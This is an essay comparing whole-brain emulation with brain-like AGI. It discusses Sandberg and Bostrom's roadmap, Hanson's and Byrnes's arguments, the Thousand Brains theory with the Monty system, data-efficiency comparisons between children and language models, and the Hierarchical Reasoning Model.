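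They define emulation more strictly than simulation. Suppose a brain in state x receives input I and produces output O according to the rules

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with rules F and G, simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F also matches the brain's rule f once the states of the two systems are paired one to one. An emulation therefore goes through the same internal steps as the brain, while a simulation may reach the same outputs in another way. Brains are probably chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow over time, so no model could emulate one exactly. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise.

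Their central hypothesis is that an emulation needs a database of low-level facts about a brain and the local rules that change its state from moment to moment, but not an explanation of why a piece of cortex is organised as it is. For example, if the brain binds the parts of a concept together through synchronised oscillations, a correct model of its neurons will oscillate too, even if its builders don't know what the oscillations are for. Some more recent advocates also expect building to come first. One of them, a writer for Asimov Press, thinks people will come to understand neuroscience by building brains in software.

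In their roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that builders would need some theory. Researchers must understand enough about function to recognise which data matter, and enough about high-level behaviour to test the result. They also note that money can quickly buy more microscopes and computers but does less to fill gaps in neuroscience. They claim that emulation needs much less theory than brain-like AI does, and their optimism depends on that theory being easy to get.

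How much theory and computing an emulation needs depends on how finely it models the brain. The roadmap adapts an eleven-level scale from workshop participant John Fiala. From level 4 to level 10, each level keeps everything in the one before and adds more.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information and its processing, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Each brain area as one module, with the links between areas |
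| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and the changing state of synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each cell |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8. Protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units |
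| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

A level 1 model needs little computing but an enormous amount of understanding, because its builders must know what each brain area computes. The physics becomes simpler towards level 11, but the computing may become impossible. In an informal poll, most people at the workshop thought that emulation would require something between levels 4 and 6. Two were more optimistic about high-level models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need elements of levels 8 and 9, although later ones could mostly run at levels 4 and 5. Fiala thought level 4 was the minimum for capturing an individual brain, but that level 6 or deeper was probably necessary to include everything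 that ion channels and chemical signals contribute. The group was small and included committed advocates of emulation, so the poll is better evidence of what they planned for than of what emulating a brain requires.

The plan works only if some level of detail is fine enough that a simulation can leave out everything smaller. Sandberg and Bostrom call this assumption scale separation. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following every atom, for example, because the two processes happen on very different scales. A turbulent fluid has no such gap, and its smallest movements affect its largest. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that emulation is infeasible if the brain has no suitable gap.

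The roadmap also rates thirteen possible complications by how likely an emulation is to need them and how hard they would be to include. It rates undiscovered neurotransmitters and neuromodulators as very likely to matter but only a minor problem, since they would resemble the known ones. Elsewhere it calls building quantitative models of how all these chemicals act "a sizeable challenge". At the time, researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. Adding one more to a program may well be easy once somebody has found out what it does, but finding that out is most of the work.

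### Hanson's argument from signals

Sandberg and Bostrom assume scale separation and propose to test it. Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, gives a reason to expect it. ("Em" is his word for an emulation.) His argument, part of which Byrnes quotes in *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, has five steps:

1. Evolution designed the brain to turn input signals into changes of state and output signals, and to do so robustly and efficiently.
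2. A brain has far more physical variables than the ones that carry signals. To keep the right relation between input and output, it has to stop the others from interfering.
3. The variables that carry signals should therefore be largely isolated from everything else in the cell.
4. Brain cells are small and have limited complexity, and most of their signals are spikes, which are easy to identify. People will eventually learn how each type of cell handles signals and how to read its state from a detailed scan.
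5. The signal processing of a brain is the sum of the signal processing of its cells. Anyone who can emulate the cells can emulate the brain, at a proportionally larger cost.

The third step can be written as a formula. Let s be the variables that carry signals, i the input, e everything else in the cells, and s′ the next signal state. Hanson's premise is then roughly that

P(s′ | s, i, e) ≈ P(s′ | s, i)

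In other words, once one knows the signals, the rest of the cell adds almost nothing to the prediction of what happens next.

In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, the science journalist John Horgan asked Hanson how engineers could emulate a brain that scientists can't explain. Hanson replied that they need to know only how each type of cell processes signals, not why this works at higher levels. In a talk on the book, he said emulation would require cheap parallel computers, scans with fine spatial and chemical detail, and models of every kind of brain cell. He thought all of these could plausibly be ready within about a century.

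Hanson needs a further premise to argue that emulation will come *first*. Based on the rate of progress in other kinds of AI, he predicted in 2016 that they would be less than halfway to human-level abilities when ems arrive. The argument about signals doesn't support this forecast about engineering, so a reader could accept all five steps and still expect engineered AI to arrive first.

Hanson's main evidence for isolation in *Signal Mappers Decouple* (2011) is the artificial ear, which he says 200,000 people already used. Nobody had to model the ear's tissue the way forecasters model the weather. A person with one natural and one artificial ear could probably tell them apart, but the artificial one performs most of the same functions. He adds that people can still do most jobs after a knock on the head or a moderate dose of a drug that interferes with neurotransmitters. He claims only that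 an emulation that worked like a slightly drugged person would be good enough to replace human workers.

The ear is good evidence that engineers can leave out molecular detail, but much weaker evidence that they can do without understanding. The designers of artificial ears knew what an ear is for, and they built a device that does the same job without copying an ear cell by cell. This is closer to Byrnes's method than to Hanson's. The evidence from drugs is also mixed. Some drugs cause hallucinations at tiny doses, so at least some of the brain's chemistry is tightly coupled to its signals. And a brain that keeps working when its chemistry is disturbed might not work if the chemistry were missing.

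Hanson wrote his 2011 post in reply to the writer Timothy Lee, who had argued that one computer can emulate another only because people designed both, and a specification shows which details matter. The brain has no specification, Lee said, so a modeller has to guess, and small errors in the model of each neuron would compound as they do in weather forecasts. Hanson answered that the weather is a bad comparison because, unlike the brain, it was not selected to process signals. Lee's *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation* (2011) then accused him of changing his position. According to Lee, Hanson had seemed to say that engineers could simply scan neurons and port them to silicon, but now wanted them to identify the brain's "key internal signal dimensions", which Lee thought required knowing how the brain works. Hanson answered that engineers need this knowledge only for each type of cell.

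Another critic, writing for Econlib (2012), dismissed Hanson's "standard theories" of minds as signal processors as "eccentric tautologies". The premise does risk being a tautology. If researchers find that some obscure protein affects what a neuron does next, Hanson can say that the protein carries a signal and move it from e to s. If he can always do this, no discovery could count against the premise. The premise is informative only if s is small and people can find out what belongs in it without studying the whole cell. Biological examples can help show whether these conditions hold.

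### Whether the molecules matter

In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones thinks a simulation of the brain would have to include individual molecules. He starts with a mobile phone's processor, which can be described as electrons and ions, as circuit elements, or as digital logic. Engineers can ignore the electrons when they predict what the chip will do, because other engineers designed the circuit elements to behave the same way despite small physical differences. Nobody designed the brain, so Jones sees no reason to expect a clean digital layer in it. The brain's signals also keep changing its physical structure, as when a synapse grows stronger.

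Jones then argues that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. A protein can act as a logic gate if its shape, and therefore its activity, depends on which other chemicals have attached to it. Single-celled organisms use networks of such proteins to find food and avoid poisons. Neurons inherited this machinery and added electrical signals to it. He concludes that a wiring diagram is necessary for a true simulation but far from sufficient, and that simulating the molecules is beyond any foreseeable computer. BrainFacts' *Uploading the Brain* raises a similar worry about molecular variables, citing the computational neuroscientist Adrienne Fairhall.

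In *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answers that evolution does design things, and that its designs also use modules and abstraction. For example, the body has organs, and one main type of muscle that serves many purposes. Engineers already make chips whose logic can be rewired by software, so a system that remodels itself is not strange. Bones, lungs and blood are also made of molecules, but people have built replacements for organs without modelling every molecule. Randomness is easy to imitate, and most people who expect ems also expect the scans to record a lot of chemistry.

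Hanson has the stronger argument on one point. Jones shows that molecules process information inside cells, but that doesn't mean a model has to track each one. Counting how many there are in each part of the cell may be enough, which is roughly level 6 or 7 of the roadmap. Hanson's comparison with other organs is weaker, because a lung has one well-understood job, while each patch of the brain does something different. Their standards also differ, since Jones requires outputs indistinguishable from the original brain's, good enough to convince an observer of the person's identity, while Hanson only needs a competent worker.

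According to a critique in The New Atlantis, it is unclear how anyone could know which details of the brain to leave out. By analogy with a computer, anyone emulating a brain would have to identify the mind's program, the instruction set it is written in, the physical unit that carries out the instructions, and the properties of the brain that make no difference. The critique was aimed at a simulation that news reports had compared to a cat's brain. That simulation treated the neuron as the basic unit and reduced it to its electrical spikes, with no explanation of why everything else was irrelevant. Defenders of such work often say that the brain tolerates noise, so approximations will have little effect. The New Atlantis accepts that this may be true, but small errors may also add up to wildly different behaviour, and nobody knows which to expect.

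Supporters of emulation can fairly object that they don't need to identify the brain's program. If they knew the brain's basic unit and the rules it follows, a scan would supply the program, just as someone can copy software without reading it. The New Atlantis itself points out that a perfect low-level model of the brain might leave us without any understanding of the mind. Its question about which properties are irrelevant is harder to answer. Random errors in billions of neurons may cancel out, but if a model leaves out the same process in every neuron, the errors will all be in the same direction and won't cancel.

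Philosophers also question whether copying a brain's wiring diagram would reproduce a mind. According to *Everything and More*, the idea that it would assumes that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays. This is plausible for a belief, which is caused by perception and combines with desires to produce action, but less plausible for the experience of seeing green. The doubt matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to survive as an emulation, but less for AGI, which only has to match what people can do.

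### Byrnes's eight examples

Byrnes collected eight cases in which the isolation premise seems to cause problems for a modeller. Several involve influences that a model of spikes and synapses would leave out. Neurons can store information through lasting changes in which genes are active. Byrnes believes most human learning happens at synapses, but he doubts that one can ignore the rest. Astrocytes, which are not neurons, show daily rhythms of gene activity that affect an animal's sleep and movement. Many receptors set off chains of reactions rather than just letting ions into the cell, and these reactions can change almost anything about the cell, including its rules for learning, over almost any length of time.

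Other cases concern strange parts or failed models. In the thalamus, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends its output through a dendrite. Researchers have argued for half a century over two models of how eyes detect motion. A 2017 connectome of the relevant fruit fly circuit didn't settle the matter, even though it marked the synapses as excitatory or inhibitory. This example comes from Cobb's book, as does the lobster's stomach ganglion, also on the list. Besides the two cases discussed below, the only other one is the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. Nobody has reproduced its full behaviour from its parts, though a researcher at the McGovern Institute still considers a small worm the most promising place to start.

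The three-way synapse leads Byrnes to compare the number of component types in the brain with the number of functional parts that a reverse-engineer must understand. He suspects that the two numbers are about equal, so that copying without understanding saves no work. He also thinks the number of functional parts can be at most in the low thousands, because people have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which must specify the rest of the body too. Copying appeals to people partly because they assume that the brain has few types of component, arranged into a great many different circuits. Byrnes's comparison is a guess, but it undermines the assumption that describing the components must be easier than understanding how the brain works.

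A model can miss a signal entirely, and the oxytocin cells that trigger milk release are an example. They fire in synchronised bursts, as if wired into an elaborate network, but no synapses or electrical junctions link them. Byrnes, citing Gareth Leng's book, reports that researchers had to work out where the oxytocin around the cells came from if not from synapses, what triggered its release if not spikes, and what kept the cells synchronised. In Leng's 2008 model, endocannabinoids (the brain's own cannabis-like chemicals) and oxytocin from the dendrites spread through the fluid between the cells and affect their neighbours.

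A team that scanned this part of the hypothalamus for connections would have found none between the cells, so its model would have treated them as independent, and the bursts would not have lined up. Hanson could rightly reply that the drifting oxytocin is also a signal, so his claim that the brain processes signals still holds. But that claim didn't tell anyone where to look, and the spikes, the easiest signals to identify, were the wrong place to look. Sandberg and Bostrom had thought it "somewhat likely" that an emulation would need chemicals that spread in this way.

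In the case of taste aversion, the scan might find the right variable and the laboratory tests might miss what it does. The aversion forms if the sickness comes hours after the new food, but not if it comes within seconds or minutes, or after a few days. Byrnes cites Adaikkan and Rosenblum (2015) for two slow molecular changes that probably bridge the gap. A researcher might stimulate two of the neurons involved in a dish and record their responses for a minute, one from an animal that had tasted something new that morning and one from an animal that hadn't. The same stimulus could affect the two neurons differently, and the researcher would probably attribute the difference to noise.

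Describing such a neuron requires a hidden variable that changes over hours as well as the input of the last few seconds. The roadmap partly covers this, since it lists the phosphorylation of synapses (the attachment of phosphate groups to proteins) and the activity of genes among the things a scan may have to record. But a scan shows the state of these chemicals at only one moment, and learning their effects requires experiments that last as long as the effects do. An emulation could manage without an aversion to bad food, but Byrnes suspects that ordinary thought also depends on slow changes. He finds it easier to use an idea he had in mind three hours ago than one he last thought about yesterday, and an emulated scientist might need this effect.

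In both cases somebody eventually found the missing piece, and every emulation could then include it, so the examples don't show that copying is impossible. Hanson allows "a millennium at the most" for understanding how brain cells handle signals, and nothing on Byrnes's list rules that out. But the examples do suggest that people could need a long time to learn enough about the parts, and a long delay would be enough for engineered AI to come first.

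A model that produces only noise would be hard to debug, which would add to the delay. If a team suspects that it has left out ten processes, there are 1,023 combinations of one or more of them to try, and if two are essential, adding either one alone may bring no improvement. Someone who knows what a circuit is for can narrow the search by checking intermediate steps, such as whether the circuit computes a prediction error. Partial success is also hard to interpret, because a model may match the brain on every test so far and still lack something that matters in other situations.

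The roadmap's answer is to start with a small piece of living tissue. Researchers would record its activity, scan it, and compare the model with the recordings before moving on to something larger. Sandberg and Bostrom recommend the retina, whose inputs people can control and whose function they partly know. This would locate many errors, and it is the best reply to Byrnes on this point, but it works best where people already understand the tissue. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that emulation methods may be very hard to develop for the cortical column and the hippocampus because their inputs, outputs and functions are not well characterised.

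### Training a copy from recordings

Some people who accept Byrnes's pessimism about cells would avoid the cells altogether. A commenter on Byrnes's post described this approach as "lo-fi" uploading. It relies on distillation, which means training one network to reproduce the outputs of another system. The commenter argues that image-recognition networks are already partial distillations of human vision, because they learned from pictures that people had described. The mouse recorded by cameras and sensors, mentioned earlier, would be the first full test. Engineers would then train a second network to predict the first network's settings from a brain scan. In principle this requires no neuroscience, although knowledge of the brain would help engineers choose the network's design.

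A network trained only on behaviour is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition. It matches the outputs, but many different internal rules F could produce them. These rules will give the same results wherever the recordings are dense and may differ elsewhere. Another commenter gave the example of a language model trained on everything he had ever said, which might imitate him for a long time without thinking as he does. Engineers could rule out many of the wrong rules, at least for the cells they recorded, by also training the network to match recordings of brain activity. Hanson's definition is less strict, since an em only has to closely mimic the patterns of signals in a particular brain.

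The network that reads scans is the most interesting part of the proposal because it might recover memories that the animal never showed in its behaviour. To train it, engineers would need to both record and scan many animals, and the method would have to work for memories unlike those in the training set. The system belongs with engineered AI unless it includes this network, in which case it might deserve to be called an emulation. Its builders would still have to show that its internal dynamics matched the brain's, which would be harder without the cellular detail they had given up.

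### Emulation as a hedge

Distillation depends on the same techniques as engineered AI, so it would be little use if those techniques reached a limit. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, recommends work on emulation in case that happens. He starts from an argument by the AI forecaster Leopold Aschenbrenner, who estimated that the effective computing power behind AI, a measure that combines spending, better chips and better algorithms, would grow by more than ten orders of magnitude in the 2020s. Moore's law, at its best, gave one to one and a half orders of magnitude per decade. But companies can't keep raising their spending once a single computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, and the switch to specialised chips can happen only once. Aschenbrenner concludes that AGI will probably come soon or else take a long time.

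Koene is interested in the second possibility, that clusters of that size don't produce AGI. In that case, he argues, further scaling will probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. Progress would then depend on new algorithms, which may well have to come from the brain. He wants people to study whole brains because intelligence may depend on how different algorithms work together, such as those of the visual cortex and the hippocampus. He thinks no single algorithm would be enough, however much computing power it had. He also wants models of actual circuits, built from detailed scans, so that researchers can follow one thought from beginning to end and test their theories against causes instead of correlations.

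This claim is much more modest than Hanson's, because it would justify funding emulation even if engineered AI is likely to come first. It also depends on engineers not finding the missing algorithms by themselves. But Koene expects the funding to yield insight into the brain's algorithms, and Bostrom expects that same insight to lead to brain-like AI before emulation.

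## The case for finding the neocortex's own algorithm

Koene thinks intelligence depends on several of the brain's algorithms working together, but other researchers expect one algorithm to account for most of it. They believe the neocortex learns vision, language and planning by roughly the same procedure, and that AGI will arrive when somebody works out that procedure and writes it as a program. They doubt that today's networks will reach AGI without it, and they see no need to copy a whole brain.

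The best-known supporters of this view are Byrnes and Jeff Hawkins, a co-founder of Numenta. Their case depends on two claims. If the cortex is uniform, researchers have one learning procedure to find instead of dozens. And if people learn from far less data than artificial networks do, engineers probably haven't found that procedure yet.

### Cortical uniformity

In the 1950s the American neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle used fine electrodes to record from neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. When he lowered an electrode straight down, the neurons along its path all responded to the same kind of stimulus, such as a bent hair or a moving joint, in about the same place on the body. When the electrode went in at an angle, the kind of stimulus changed abruptly along the path. Mountcastle concluded that vertical columns of neurons were the cortex's basic units. *Thousand-Brains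 Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) recounts his later proposal that mammals owe their intelligence to the replication of this unit. If so, regions of the cortex would differ mainly in their connections. The visual cortex, for example, would process images because it gets signals from the eyes, not because it has a special circuit for seeing.

Evolution gives some reason to believe this. The human neocortex expanded quickly by evolutionary standards, and repeating an existing circuit should take fewer genetic changes than designing new ones. People also use their cortex to read and do algebra, which are too recent for evolution to have built circuits for them. In a comment under *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, Byrnes says that a column in a human probably does a similar calculation to a column in a rat, or to the equivalent bundle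 of cells in a bird. On this view, people are cleverer because they have many more columns with suitable connections between regions.

The most striking experiments used ferrets, which are born with immature visual systems. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT operated on newborn ferrets, destroying the optic nerve's normal targets in one hemisphere and cutting off the auditory part of the thalamus from the ears. Fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which still sent its output to the auditory cortex. In 2000 the team reported that neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. Neurons that preferred similar angles lay near one another, forming a map less orderly than the one in a normal visual cortex.

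A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use these signals. The researchers trained ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light, with the light placed so that its signals reached only the normal hemisphere. They then presented a light whose signals reached only the rewired hemisphere. The ferrets went to the spout for lights, so signals that had passed through the auditory cortex guided their behaviour as vision would. Their vision through this route was coarser than normal.

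Similar changes occur in people. When someone who has been blind since early childhood reads Braille, the visual cortex becomes active, and magnetic pulses that disrupt it cause reading errors.

These results show that the input has a large effect on what a region learns to do, but they are weaker evidence that every region learns in the same way. The ferret experiments compared two primary sensory regions, both of which receive detailed signals from the thalamus, so they provide little evidence about the prefrontal cortex. The untidy maps also suggest that the auditory cortex has some structure of its own.

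Regions of the cortex also differ physically in more than the thickness of layer 4. The neuroscientist Guy Elston found that a pyramidal neuron in a monkey's prefrontal cortex can have more than ten times as many spines as one in the primary visual cortex. Spines are the small knobs on dendrites that receive most of the excitatory synapses. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute sorted cells from two distant regions of the mouse cortex into 133 types, based on which genes were active. The two regions shared nearly all the inhibitory types, but most of the excitatory types occurred in only one region.

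Someone who believes in uniformity can treat such differences as settings. An engineer can run the same learning program in different places with different numbers of inputs per unit or different learning rates, and evolution could have produced the same kind of variation. But different genes could also produce different rules for changing synapses, and nobody knows the cortex's learning rule well enough to check. Byrnes calls the neocortex only "uniform-ish", which is sensible but makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because almost any difference could count as a setting.

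The doubts about the column are stronger. Jonathan Horton and Daniel Adams found that some squirrel monkeys have clear columns for the left and right eye while others have almost none. Nobody has found a matching difference in how well the monkeys see. In the title of a 2005 review, Horton and Adams called the column "a structure without a function". In mice and rats, neurons in the visual cortex prefer lines at particular angles, but neurons with different preferences are mixed together instead of forming columns. Visible columns therefore can't be necessary for this kind of vision. The neocortex could still be uniform without them, since a circuit can repeat across a sheet of tissue without clear boundaries between the copies. The evidence is a bigger problem for designs that give each column a definite job.

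The technology company Galois makes a broader objection in *The Promise of AGI and Neuroscience, or "Hold your Horses"*. It argues that human intelligence is a property of the whole brain, which runs several learning and memory systems in parallel, and that AI researchers may overrate the cortex because its regular layers look like an artificial network. (One of its examples is wrong. It says the visual region V1 has 50 types of interneuron, but the study it cites is about the spinal cord, where "V1" names a class of neurons.) AI builders would still need substitutes for the rest of the brain, and Hawkins and Byrnes handle this problem quite differently.

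### Hawkins's Thousand Brains theory and Monty

Hawkins thinks that each column is a small, semi-independent learning system that builds models of whole objects. A column in the touch region receives signals from only a small patch of skin, but as the finger moves over a cup, the column can record the sensation at each place and gradually build a model of the cup. To do this it needs a reference frame, a set of coordinates fixed to the cup. Hawkins suggests that columns get one from neurons like grid cells, which neuroscientists discovered in a region next to the hippocampus and which track an animal's position as it moves. The brain would have thousands of models of the cup in different columns, which is why the theory is called "Thousand Brains".

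Monty is the first software built on the theory, and *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) explains that it is named after Mountcastle. Its central part, the learning module, corresponds to a column. For each small patch of an object, a sensor reports the location, the direction the surface faces, its curvature and its colour. During training, Monty also receives the object's name and orientation. The learning module converts each report into the object's own coordinates and stores it.

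To recognise an object, the module keeps a list of hypotheses. Each one consists of an object, a rotation R, a location x on the object, and a score for the evidence so far. When the sensor moves by v, every hypothesis updates its location by the rule

x ← x + R⁻¹v

where R⁻¹ turns the movement into the object's coordinates. The module then compares what the sensor reports with what it has stored near x. A good match raises the score, and a surface that faces the wrong way lowers it. The wrong colour can't lower it, because the designers wanted Monty to rely on shape, as people do. If the two best hypotheses are a mug and a soup can, the module can also send the sensor to the place where they would differ most, which is where the handle should be.

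Several modules can reach a decision faster by voting. Suppose one module's hypothesis is that its sensor is on the rim of a mug. It can use the distance and direction to a second module's sensor to calculate that the second sensor should be on the handle. It sends this prediction to the second module, which raises the score of any hypothesis that matches. The modules' hypotheses therefore have to agree on how the mug is positioned as well as on what the object is.

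Leadholm and colleagues of the Thousand Brains Project tested Monty in simulation on 77 household objects, after training it on each one in 14 orientations. It identified 98.6 per cent correctly in familiar orientations. Accuracy fell to 88.1 per cent with noisy sensors and new orientations, and to 73.1 per cent when every surface also appeared the same bright blue.

They also compared it with vision transformers, which apply the attention mechanism to images. After one view of each object, Monty reached about 50 per cent accuracy and a transformer trained from scratch reached about 30 per cent. A transformer that had already trained on 14 million images learned to name the objects about as quickly as Monty, but it was much worse at judging their orientation. Including that earlier training, the transformer used roughly 528 million times as many arithmetic operations as Monty.

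In another test, both systems learned the 77 objects one at a time, without revisiting earlier ones. Monty remembered nearly all the objects, while the transformer showed "catastrophic forgetting". The transformer stores everything in the same weights, so training it to recognise a new object changes the weights it used for the old ones. Monty only adds points to the model of the object in front of it. People are more like Monty in this respect, and can even benefit from seeing similar examples together.

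These results are impressive for such a small system, but they come from Monty's developers and from a task that suits it. The programmers gave Monty a three-dimensional space and the rules for moving and rotating things within it, whereas the transformers had to learn geometry from examples. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that the method resembles one robots use to find their position on a map. The comparison therefore shows that built-in geometry greatly reduces the data needed for a task about shapes. It doesn't show that the cortex works this way, and Leadholm and colleagues don't claim that Monty is biologically realistic at the level of neurons.

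Hawkins's most important claim for AGI is that the cortex uses reference frames for everything, including mathematics and ideas about society. Work on Monty hasn't tested this. The 2025 version handled only single, rigid objects, and the computation it needed to recognise one grew in proportion to the number of objects it had learned.

### Byrnes's learning and steering systems

Byrnes doesn't expect the cortex's learning procedure to be enough by itself. In the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he divides the brain into two parts. The learning subsystem takes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. Its connections start out more or less random at the local level, like the weights of an untrained network, and it becomes useful only as it learns. The steering subsystem, mainly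 the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate reflexes and drives. He compares it to the "business logic" in a company's software, a long list of special rules such as which form to attach for which client. The brain's equivalents include rules for when to shiver and which muscles to contract to vomit.

The steering subsystem also supplies rewards, such as a positive one for eating when hungry and a negative one for stubbing a toe. Byrnes thinks the learning subsystem uses these rewards for model-based reinforcement learning, in which it builds a model of the world, predicts how rewarding a plan would be, and becomes more likely to choose plans that turn out well. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, learns from a much simpler reward of +1 for winning. Byrnes says the brain's system belongs to the same broad family as existing programs but isn't exactly like any of them.

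This division makes the cortex's lack of innate knowledge less of a problem for AI builders. They would need to find the learning procedure, but could write their own reward function instead of deciphering the hypothalamus. But they couldn't leave steering out. Byrnes thinks a child's cortex needs signals from beneath it to mark human speech as worth attending to. If many such signals guide what a child learns, the innate part could be harder to replace than his division suggests. He also makes the strong claim that a newborn's cortex does hardly anything useful yet. Newborns turn towards face-like patterns within hours of birth, so his theory requires older structures beneath the cortex to produce this behaviour.

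Hawkins and Byrnes both place the algorithm in the neocortex but disagree about what it does. Monty builds its models without any reward, and its developers have left reinforcement learning for later, whereas Byrnes considers reward central. This much disagreement between two of the leading supporters of a single cortical algorithm suggests that neuroscience has not yet narrowed the search very far.

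Byrnes also expects foundation models, the large networks behind today's chatbots, to stop improving before they become very powerful. In the interview, he gives the example that ChatGPT could not found a company and build it into a billion-dollar business. He won't explain the underlying limit in public because, if he is right, the explanation might help people build AGI sooner. Outsiders therefore have to judge his forecast by other evidence.

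### Learning from less

The best public argument for a missing algorithm is that people learn from much less data than AI systems do. A 12-year-old has heard about 100 million words, according to *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong from June 2026. The post also gives the size of the training data for several open models. Llama 3.1 trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. The ratios are

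15,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 150,000

40,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 400,000

A token is about three-quarters of an English word, so these models read roughly 110,000 to 300,000 words for every word the child heard. (The post calls the difference "roughly four orders of magnitude", but its own figures give more than five.)

People also keep learning. A new employee who makes a mistake on Monday can remember it on Friday and do better, because the experience has changed their brain. A language model can use a correction that is still in the text it is reading, but its weights normally stay fixed after training. Engineers can train it further, but this risks catastrophic forgetting. Even if the comparison of words is unfair, this difference in how people and models learn still needs an explanation.

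The LessWrong post accepts that there is a gap but argues that most of it has ordinary causes, mainly that people start with a great deal of knowledge. A teenager who learns to drive in thirty hours has already spent nearly two decades learning how objects move and what other people are likely to do. A 2018 experiment by Rachit Dubey and colleagues shows how much such knowledge matters. People finished a simple platform game in less than two minutes, but took more than twenty when the researchers disguised its objects so that players could no longer recognise a ladder or an enemy. Language models can also learn quickly once they have a good foundation, and many can use an unfamiliar notation after a single example.

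Children also learn from what they see. The post estimates that the eyes send the brain about 12 million bits per second, after an allowance for the overlap between them. Over the 200 million seconds that a child is awake before the age of 12, this comes to

1.2 × 10⁷ × 2 × 10⁸ = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

A training text of 40 trillion tokens, at about four bits of information each, contains

4 × 10¹³ × 4 = 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits

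By this measure the child receives about 15 times as much data as the model. But Byrnes points out in the comments that people born blind are just as intelligent as anyone else, as are people who are both deaf and blind. He thinks more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data is visual, though he hadn't checked the figure. If so, a blind child receives at most about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits. The model's text contains nearly seven times as much, so the child again learns from less data, but the difference is far smaller than the count of words suggests. The comparison depends heavily on the unit, since most of what reaches the eye is repetitive and nobody knows how much of it contributes to intelligence.

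Size is another possible cause. Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance, and the brain has perhaps 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of weights in Claude Mythos, one of the largest AI models. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that a language model's loss roughly follows

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants. An infinitely large network would remove the middle term, so the last term could grow to take its place and D could shrink. For a model that balances size and data in the cheapest way, the published constants imply that D would fall by a factor of seven to nine. A commenter on *scaling hypothesis 2 are humans just more over parameterized* makes the same point. Size saves about one order of magnitude, and there are three to six to explain. Companies often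 train smaller models on more text than this balance recommends, so size would explain somewhat more of their gap. But it can't explain nearly all of it unless the formula fails for networks as large as the brain.

The post's remaining explanation, which is close to Byrnes's own view, is that language models lack the kind of world model that lets a brain practise in imagination. The post points to programs that have one. Dreamer 4, from DeepMind, learned to collect diamonds in Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play, without playing the game during training. After about two hours of practice on each of 26 Atari games, EfficientZero V2 scored well above human players on average. But it beat them on only 15 of the games, and in Private Eye, which requires long exploration for rare rewards, it scored 100 against almost 70,000 for a person.

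Byrnes argues that imagined practice should count as experience when measuring how efficiently a program learns. If AlphaZero needed 40 million games against itself, he wants that number reported even if a later program could simulate most of the games internally. A person who replays a memory isn't paying attention to new input, so for people such practice largely replaces experience instead of multiplying it. This is a fair objection to claims that current programs learn as efficiently as people, but it matters less to a company with plenty of computers and little data.

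He also proposes a cleaner test, in which a general learning program spends the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, and then learns to drive in thirty hours. He argues that this would be much easier than what self-driving companies have done, so somebody would already have used such a program if it existed. The post's author replies that there is a 60 per cent chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of real driving. The author agrees that a few ideas are missing, especially for learning continuously, but expects them to resemble existing methods and to need more computing.

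The reply rebuts the simple argument that a ratio of 100,000 or more shows how much better the brain's algorithm is. It doesn't account for the gap in continual learning, which its author counts among the missing pieces. But engineers built Dreamer and EfficientZero without first understanding the cortex, and they could solve continual learning the same way. The case for brain-like AI therefore needs examples of ideas from the cortex that improved a system.

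### Brain-inspired systems in 2025 and 2026

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) looked like such an example. Sapient, a company in Singapore, released it in June 2025 and said it drew on the way the brain processes information in a hierarchy and at several speeds. HRM has two connected modules, one that updates slowly and works like a planner and one that updates quickly and fills in the details. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training tasks, it reportedly solved 41 per cent of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second.

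ARC Prize, which runs the test, investigated these results in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. HRM scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, which ARC Prize considered impressive for such a small model, and 2 per cent on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and changed nothing else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of HRM without any tuning. HRM also did more computing per weight, which may account for part of the remaining difference.

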